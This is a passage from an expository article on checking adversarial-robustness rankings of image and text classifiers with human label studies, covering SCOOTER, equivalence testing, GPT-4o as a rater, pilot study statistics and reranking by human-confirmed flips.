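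Part of the problem is that the search looks for images where the classifier's label differs from the class the generator was asked to produce, and some of these are the generator's mistakes. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) measured this with an ordinary digit generator in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*. When the classifier's label differed from the requested digit, people saw the requested digit only 66% of the time. In the other third of cases, the classifier may have been right. GREAT Score gives a classifier zero whenever its label differs from the requested class, including in these cases.

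Dunn and colleagues then trained the generator further so that its images would still look like digits but fool a particular classifier, one with a mathematical guarantee against small pixel changes. This raised the share with the intended label to 80%. When they repeated the experiment with a classifier that had no such protection, the share was 90%.

The difference between 80% and 90% matters for a ranking. Suppose each classifier flips on 30 of 100 images. If the shares apply to those flips, the protected classifier has 24 real failures and the other has 27, but counting flips would make them look equally robust. The protected classifier's lower share fits the claim by Zhao and colleagues that variants drift into another class mainly for the stronger classifiers. But of the two classifiers in the results of Song and colleagues, the one with the stronger guarantee had slightly more images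 with the intended label.

In *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) got much better results by making small changes to generated pictures of scenes, cars and cats. They used StyleGAN, a generator with separate controls for style (such as viewpoint, furniture and colour) and noise (fine detail). They adjusted these controls in small steps and stopped as soon as the classifier's prediction changed. Three workers then labelled each of 4,800 images.

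The majority label was correct for 99.2% of the images. It was correct for 99.7% of those with changed noise and 98.7% of those with changed style, where the method sometimes added or removed whole objects. These figures are high partly because it takes a much larger change to turn a bedroom into a church than a 3 into a 5.

We can't directly compare these percentages with the 71.9% for altered texts, because a majority vote can be right even when some of the voters are wrong. If each person is right 88.8% of the time, as with the unaltered reviews, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of five people is right about 98.8% of the time.

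Both teams also asked people to spot the artificial images, but we again learn little about labels from the answers. Song and colleagues showed people a generated digit next to a real one, and people picked out the generated one 77% to 78% of the time. Poursaeed and colleagues asked people to judge each image separately as real or fake. People took 74.7% of StyleGAN's unaltered pictures for real, compared with 74.3% of those with changed noise and 70.8% of those with changed style, so most of the "fake" judgements were due to the generator rather than the attack.

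### SCOOTER

Some attacks on image classifiers recolour photographs or redraw them with diffusion models, and their developers often describe the results as imperceptible. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested this description on three recolouring attacks (SemAdv, cAdv and NCF) and three diffusion attacks (DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA).

The study started with 2,966 ImageNet photographs that a ResNet-50 trained to resist attack had classified correctly. Volunteers had to pass a test for colour blindness and then spot the edited image in at least five of six pairs. Those who passed rated 50 unaltered photographs and 50 altered by one of the attacks, along with six images used as attention checks. After these checks, 346 participants remained, at least 50 for each attack.

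The scale ran from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). This gives more information than a yes-or-no question, because someone with a faint suspicion can choose −1.

### How to show that two averages are the same

If nobody can see the alterations, altered and unaltered photographs should get about the same average rating. The usual statistical test can't establish that they do. It assumes there is no difference, and a large p-value means only that the data don't contradict that assumption. A study with five inattentive participants would almost always get a large p-value, however obvious the alterations were.

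An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the averages differ by more than some margin, and requires the data to rule this out. Fazlija and colleagues set the margin at 0.2 rating points, based on simulations of how much the average rating of unaltered photographs could vary between groups of participants.

A difference can exceed the margin in either direction, so the procedure consists of two one-sided tests. Let d be the average rating of the real photographs minus that of the altered ones, and SE the standard error of d. The two statistics are

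t₁ = (d + 0.2) / SE and t₂ = (0.2 − d) / SE

A large t₁ rules out that the altered photographs look more real than the unaltered ones by 0.2 or more, and a large t₂ rules out that they look less real by that much. The attack passes only if both statistics are significant at the 0.05 level, which with a large sample means that each must exceed about 1.645.

Three invented attacks show how the two approaches differ:

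| d | SE | p in the usual test | Larger p in the equivalence test | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.16 | Too little data to say |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.006 | Equivalent |
| 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 | Different, but by less than the margin |

The usual test detects no difference between the originals and the images from the first two attacks, but of these, only the second attack's images have been shown to look as real as the originals. The test does detect a difference for the third attack, because the study was precise enough to pick up a tiny one, but the third attack's images still pass the equivalence test because the difference is too small to matter.

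### Six attacks, none equivalent

None of the six real attacks passed. The table lists the average ratings, together with two automatic judgements discussed below.

| Attack | Altered photos | Real photos | Difference | Share that GPT-4o rated as modified | Points from quality metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 29% | 17 |
| ACA | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 61% | 11 |
| SemAdv | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 89% | 21 |
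| DiffAttack | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 89% | 21 |
| cAdv | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 90% | 19 |
| NCF | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 95% | 31 |

The differences here show that people can see the alterations, because even the smallest is more than five times the equivalence margin. A failed equivalence test alone wouldn't prove this, just as a non-significant result in an ordinary significance test wouldn't prove that people can't see them.

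The difference between the ratings of real and altered photographs is a better measure than the rating of the altered photographs alone. The real photographs came from the same collection in every experiment, but participants rated them lower when they saw them alongside images from AdvPP or ACA. When people can't easily find the alterations, they seem to become suspicious of the real photographs too.

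AdvPP's images looked the most real, but the attack changed the classifier's answer on only 8% of the photographs, compared with 92% for NCF. SemAdv, the simplest attack, succeeded on only 14%, yet its images looked less real than AdvPP's, so a low success rate doesn't guarantee subtle changes.

The participants rated how altered the photographs looked, but never said what they showed, even though Fazlija and colleagues' definition of a successful attack requires the human label to stay the same. Ranking the attacks by how well they preserve meaning could easily give a different order. NCF turned much of one photograph of a lizard red, which looks absurd but still shows a lizard. ACA came second on apparent realism, but Fazlija and colleagues describe its images as entirely new pictures that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with an abstract version of the main object. If a classifier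 changes its answer on such a picture, we can't tell whether it is wrong until someone labels the picture.

### GPT-4o and image metrics as raters

A SCOOTER study costs about £215 per attack, so Fazlija and colleagues tried two cheaper substitutes. One was the multimodal model GPT-4o, which they gave the same instructions and scale as the participants, for up to about $5 per attack. It rated 96% of the real photographs as real. For four of the six attacks, it rated 89% to 95% of the altered photographs as modified, but only 61% for ACA and 29% for AdvPP.

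GPT-4o's average ratings put the attacks in nearly the same order as the human differences, with a rank correlation of 0.83. But it was wrong about AdvPP, the attack for which a tester would most need help. It rated AdvPP's images +0.50 on average, while people rated them −0.52, so a tester who used GPT-4o alone would have concluded that they mostly look real. Newer models may do better, but testers would first need to compare their ratings with people's in the same way.

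The other substitute was a set of eight automatic measures of image quality. Most of them use a neural network to convert each image into a list of features, then compare the altered collection with the real one. Fazlija and colleagues ranked the attacks on each measure and added up points for each rank. NCF came first, although people found it the least realistic. The combined ranking and the human ranking have a correlation of about −0.75, so choosing the attack with the worst score would have worked better than choosing the one with the best.

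This may be because the features mostly describe what a photograph shows, and change little when a lizard turns red. If so, the metrics may partly reflect whether the content is preserved, but nobody has compared them with human labels for these images. TOPIQ, which compares each altered photograph with its original, agreed best with people, but its correlation with the human ratings of individual images rarely exceeded 0.3.

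### Which changes need a human check

The evidence on labels supports different treatment for different kinds of change:

| Change | Evidence on labels | What the tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to generated scenes | Majority label correct for 98.7% to 99.7% | Assume that the label is the same |
| Typos that leave the words readable | Best agreement between annotators in Adversarial GLUE | Usually assume it, but look at misspelt key words |
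| Synonyms in reviews | 75% to 87% of answers match, against 89% for originals | Check a sample for each classifier |
| Words that a language model finds plausible | 55% to 71% of answers match | Check every flip |
| Digits generated to fool a classifier | 80% to 90% keep the intended label, but only about half of the 1s | Check every flip |
| Recoloured photographs | No label question in SCOOTER | Check a sample, and every flip where colour defines the category |
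| Photographs redrawn by diffusion | No label question in SCOOTER | Check every flip |

The exception for typos covers cases such as "apitpul", which Cho and colleagues found in place of "capital". The synonym results come from sentiment tasks, so a tester who swaps words in an entailment task should check every flipped prediction until a sample shows that this is unnecessary.

Zhao and colleagues ran a small pilot test of their latent search, but none of the other studies tested it. The variants it generates probably belong in several rows of the table. A slightly fainter stroke in a 5 resembles a small StyleGAN change, but a sentence that changes from describing a man walking his dog to a man winning a race needs a new label.

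For images, it makes sense to check the most distant adversaries first, because a larger step in latent space is more likely to turn the digit into another one. This shortcut may not work for text, where one antonym can reverse a review's meaning when ten clumsy synonyms would not. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the share of words that an attack had changed and how often people gave the original label.

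## How can a user study confirm or overturn a ranking?

If latent distance ranks classifiers correctly, people should find that the higher-ranked classifier's adversaries differ more from the originals. Zhao and colleagues checked this in a pilot study. For digits, they chose 20 test images, two of each digit, and generated two adversaries for each image, one against the random forest and one against LeNet. They collected 13 responses to each question. For the entailment task, they used 20 pairs of premise and sentence, with one altered sentence for the LSTM and another for the TreeLSTM, and collected four responses to each question.

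| Question | Lower-ranked classifier | Higher-ranked classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Does the digit look handwritten? | Random forest: 88% | LeNet: 71% |
| Which digit is closer to the original? | Random forest: 87% | LeNet: 13% |
| Is the sentence grammatical? | LSTM: 86% | TreeLSTM: 78% |
| Is the sentence similar to the original? | LSTM: 81% | TreeLSTM: 58% |

For LeNet, participants also compared the latent search with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel slightly in whichever direction raises the classifier's error. They found the latent search's changes more natural 78% of the time. This supports the claim that the adversaries are natural, but it doesn't test the ranking. The result may depend on the size of the pixel shifts, which the tester chooses.

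### What the answers say about the flips

The participants' answers agree with the ranking. LeNet and the TreeLSTM had larger average latent distances than the classifiers they were compared with, and people found the adversaries for these two less like the originals. Latent distance therefore seems to follow the difference people perceive, at least on average, as Zhao and colleagues conclude.

The same answers suggest that many of the flips may not have been errors. In 42% of responses, participants did not find the TreeLSTM's altered sentence similar to the original. If the correct label had changed too, the TreeLSTM's prediction should have changed, as it should have for the man "lost in a bed". We know even less about the digits, because participants had to pick the closer adversary even if neither still showed the original digit.

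Even if every "not similar" response marked a correct flip, the TreeLSTM would still look more robust, because the search would have found real failures on 58% of sentences for the TreeLSTM and 81% for the LSTM. But on many inputs the TreeLSTM's latent distance would no longer be the distance to a failure, and its adversaries would be poor evidence of what is wrong with it.

The ranking could reverse if the TreeLSTM's answer had stayed the same at shorter distances even though the meaning had really changed. The pilot could not detect this because participants saw only adversaries, which are variants that changed the classifier's answer. Participants would also have to label variants that left the answer unchanged.

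Participants also weren't asked for the label. A label can stay the same when the meaning changes, so the share of TreeLSTM flips that were correct could be well below 42%.

### Eighty responses or twenty sentences

With 20 sentences and four responses each, there are 80 responses per classifier. The usual test for a difference between two percentages is

z = (0.81 − 0.58) / √(0.81 × 0.19 / n + 0.58 × 0.42 / n)

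If all 80 responses are independent, n = 80 and z is about 3.3, so a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 1,000 studies. But four people who read the same altered sentence will tend to agree about it. If they always agreed, the study would have only 20 independent responses, one per sentence. Then n = 20, z is about 1.6, and the p-value is about 0.10, which is not significant.

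The same calculation for all four questions gives very different results:

| Comparison | z if all responses are independent | z if only the 20 items are |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the original: 87% against an even split | 11.9 | 3.3 |
| Looks handwritten: 88% against 71% | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| Similar to the original: 81% against 58% | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Grammatical: 86% against 78% | 1.3 | 0.7 |

Only the result on which digit is closer is significant either way. For the similarity of sentences, the truth lies somewhere between the two columns. If ρ is the correlation between two people's responses to the same sentence, 80 responses are worth about

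80 / (1 + 3ρ)

independent ones. The difference between the LSTM and the TreeLSTM is significant as long as ρ is below about 0.59. That is quite possible for a question as vague as "is it similar?", but Zhao and colleagues didn't publish the responses to each sentence, so nobody can calculate ρ. Those responses would also allow a paired comparison, which might be more precise because both classifiers had the same 20 originals.

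A later study supports the pilot's figure for the TreeLSTM. In *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Attacks*, Dia, Barshan and Babanezhad (2019) used the same method against the TreeLSTM to make 20 sentence pairs, then asked people whether the altered sentences were similar to the originals. People said yes 56.3% of the time, close to the pilot's 58%. The study didn't repeat the test for the LSTM, so the evidence for a difference between the two classifiers still comes from the pilot.

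### A design for checking a ranking

The following design is a proposal rather than an established protocol, although researchers have used some of its parts:

1. Choose the inputs at random, use the same ones for every classifier, and decide in advance how far the search will go.
2. For each input, prepare four kinds of image or sentence: the original, the generator's unperturbed copy of it, each classifier's adversary, and a random variant at a similar latent distance on which the answer didn't change.
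3. Show each person only one version of each input, in random order, without revealing which classifier it was made for or what the classifier answered.
4. Ask for the label first, with "none of these" as an option. Show the original and ask about similarity only after the person has labelled everything.
5. Analyse the responses in a way that allows for both repeated items and repeated raters.

Hiding the classifiers' identities matters most when the raters are the researchers, who may expect the better classifier's adversaries to look stranger. Raters have to label each variant before they judge its similarity to the original, because someone who has just seen a clear 4 may still see a 4 in an ambiguous variant.

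Without the originals as a baseline, we can't tell whether 58% is low only because the sentences changed or partly because participants were strict. The originals also give the tester the correct labels, which makes it possible to exclude inputs that a classifier had already misclassified before they were changed. The unperturbed copies show how much damage the inverter and generator do before the search begins.

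If people label the random variants as reliably as the originals but disagree more about the adversaries, the search is picking out variants whose label has changed. If people give a random variant a new label, the classifier has missed a real change. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a study with this kind of control, which used 250 texts from three datasets and made a random and an adversarial version of each. Two people annotated each example, and nobody saw more than one version of a text. People did about as well on the random versions as on the originals, and slightly worse on the adversarial ones.

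Twenty items per classifier are too few for most purposes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 81% and 58%, a tester needs about 59 items per classifier, if each item counts once. For a difference between 85% and 75%, the number rises to about 250. Adding raters makes each item's label more reliable, but it can't substitute for adding items. A tester who wants to show that two classifiers' adversaries keep their labels equally often needs an equivalence test, as in SCOOTER.

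For the analysis, a mixed-effects model handles both kinds of repetition:

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × T + u(item) + v(rater)

T is 1 for one classifier's adversaries and 0 for the other's, so β measures the difference between the two sets. u accounts for some inputs being easier than others, and v for some people saying "yes" more readily. A simpler method is to take the majority label for each item and compare the classifiers input by input with a sign test. This loses some information but avoids treating four opinions about one sentence as independent observations.

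### Reranking by confirmed flips

Once people have labelled the adversaries, the tester can rank the classifiers again by the distance to the nearest confirmed flip. A flip is confirmed as a real failure if the classifier's original answer was right and people still give the variant the original label.

Discarding the adversaries that people reject and averaging the remaining distances can make the better classifier look worse. When people reject an adversary, the classifier had a good reason to change its answer, and the search found no failure closer than that. The tester should keep searching outwards and show people the next-nearest flip until they confirm one or the search reaches its limit. If the limit is 2.0 and nobody has confirmed a flip, the failure distance is "more than 2.0". Statisticians call this a censored observation, and it also occurs when a medical trial ends before some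 patients have relapsed.

In this invented example, two classifiers read eight digits correctly, and the search stops at 2.0:

| Digit | A: first flip | A: first confirmed flip | B: first flip | B: first confirmed flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | none | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.0 | none | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 1.2 | none | 1.5 | 1.5 |
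| 7 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 1.6 | none | 1.9 | none |

B ranks as more robust when measured by first flips. Its average distance is 1.34, compared with 1.10 for A, and its adversary is farther away on seven of the eight digits. But people rejected six of A's first flips and only one of B's because the digit really had changed.

By confirmed flips, A withstands larger changes on five digits and B on two. On digit 8, neither has a confirmed flip, so we can't say which is better. If we count each "none" as 2.0, which is the least it could be, the averages are 1.66 for A and 1.35 for B, and the order reverses. Discarding the rejected flips would have given 0.90 for A and 1.26 for B, which makes the wrong order look even more convincing. (Eight digits are too few for a firm conclusion, since a sign test on five wins against two gives a p-value of 0.45.)

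The table also shows why B did so well at first. On digit 2, people saw a different digit in A's adversary at distance 0.8, but B didn't change its answer until 1.1. If the search was thorough, B must have kept its old answer on A's adversary, which was a mistake. The same applies to digits 3, 4, 6 and 8. The tester can confirm all five mistakes by sending A's rejected adversaries to B, which takes five queries and no further labels.

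A reversal like this can happen only if the lower-ranked classifier has more rejected flips. In the pilot, people found the higher-ranked classifier's adversaries less similar, so reranking would probably have confirmed the order unless that classifier had also missed real changes. Jacobsen and colleagues observed such misses in a classifier that resisted small perturbations. It recognised only 38% of the digits whose label had changed, compared with 54% for an ordinary classifier.

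### How much rejected images can change a score

A user study can correct a classifier's robustness score by more than the gap between leading classifiers. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier that was still right on 73.71% of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images after a standard set of attacks, compared with the previous record of 71.07%. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 altered images that the classifier got wrong. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence.

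By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the human raters and the classifier chose the same wrong class, so the attack had apparently drawn a convincing picture of something else. Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid images and recalculated the score:

7,371 / (10,000 − 727) = 79.49%

Treating the 727 images as censored gives a range instead. The score is 73.71% if a different attack could have fooled the classifier on every one of them without changing the label, and 80.98% if no such attack exists for any of them. The range is more than seven percentage points wide, while the new classifier beat the old record by less than three.

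The older classifier's score would rise as well, so the record may still have been deserved. Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that images made to fool a more robust network are also more likely to fool people. If so, the correction would usually raise the more robust classifier's score more, as in the pilot. But they checked the images for only one classifier, and a new ranking would need the same check for each.

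### Two recent studies with human checks

When every classifier gets the same altered inputs, one set of human labels is enough for all of them. If k of those inputs are invalid, removing them changes the difference between two classifiers' numbers of correct answers by at most k, so it can't reverse a lead of more than k.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compares 36 image classifiers trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. One of its tests covers each photograph with a grid of coloured hexagons. Six people identified 25 photographs at each of four opacity levels, choosing from ten categories without a time limit. Five classifiers chose from the same categories on the full collection. Opacity runs from 0 to 255, and the other figures are accuracies in percent.

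| Opacity | People | ResNet-50 trained on masks | DINOv2-B | CLIP | ViT | Ordinary ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| 64 | 97.3 | 99.1 | 99.3 | 96.3 | 98.2 | 89.3 |
| 96 | 96.0 | 97.4 | 95.8 | 87.4 | 90.0 | 52.1 |
| 128 | 93.3 | 87.2 | 86.5 | 69.1 | 59.5 | 26.2 |

People were right at least 93% of the time, so most of the masked photographs were still recognisable. The ordinary ResNet-50's collapse is therefore a real weakness. At the highest opacity, at most about 7% of the images seem to be invalid. CLIP leads ViT by nearly 10 points, which is more than that share, but the specially trained ResNet-50 leads DINOv2-B by only 0.6 points. With only 25 photographs, the true share could be well above 7%.

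Zimmerli and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that people were more robust than the models at every opacity level. Three models beat the human average at opacity 64, and one did at 96. At 128, people led the best model by about 6 points. That lead is significant if all 150 human answers are independent (z is about 3.0), but not if only the 25 photographs are (z is about 1.2). They also write that the best models misclassified about 13% of images that people identify correctly, but the 13% is the models' error rate on the whole collection, and nobody asked people about most of those images.

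A user study also can't show which ranking to use when two valid tests disagree. ViT beats CLIP at opacities 64 and 96 but loses to it at 128. People could recognise most of the photographs at all three opacities, so both rankings reflect real differences, and a customer has to decide which opacity is closest to the conditions they expect.

Text needs a stricter check, because a small edit can remove the answer to a question. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) tested how well language models answer questions about a passage after replacing it with another version from Wikipedia's edit history. They kept an edited passage only if it still contained the accepted answers to at least one question. In one case, an editor had added names to a list of University of Chicago alumni. Before the edit, GPT-3.5 correctly named Jon Corzine when asked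 which Goldman Sachs CEO was on the list. After the edit, it named Jon Winkelreid, whom the new version describes as the bank's former chief operating officer. The new version still listed Corzine as CEO, so the changed answer was the model's error and not a result of the edit removing the correct answer.

To check the flips, the researchers took 210 edited passages on which at least one of 16 smaller models had switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Two annotators saw only the edited passage and the question. They selected the shortest answer in the text, or left the answer blank if they thought there was none. The researchers compared these answers with the accepted ones, and a third annotator settled disagreements. By this test, 86% of the flips were valid. The annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.77, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The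 first two annotators cost £168, at 40 pence each per example.

This protocol puts the label question first and never shows the original, so it avoids the main faults of the 2018 pilot. But it has no unaltered controls, so some of the 14% that failed may be ordinary human mistakes. Wu and colleagues also give a single figure for all 16 models, so we can't tell whether some models had more invalid flips than others. They could calculate this from the labels they already have, because they know which models failed on each passage.

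The difference could matter for close comparisons. They also tested larger models on 234 questions, chosen because edits had misled the smaller ones:

| Model | Original passages | Edited passages | Net loss | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.0% | 81.2% | 16 questions | 7.8% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 85.9% | 17 questions | 7.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.0% | 83.3% | 18 questions | 8.5% |
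| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.6% | 73.9% | 32 questions | 15.6% |

If 14% of these questions were invalid too, that would be about 33, nearly twice as many as GPT-4o lost. The order of the first three models, which differ by one question each, could easily change if people checked every question. Llama 3.1 8B would move up only if nearly all of its extra losses were on invalid questions, which is unlikely.
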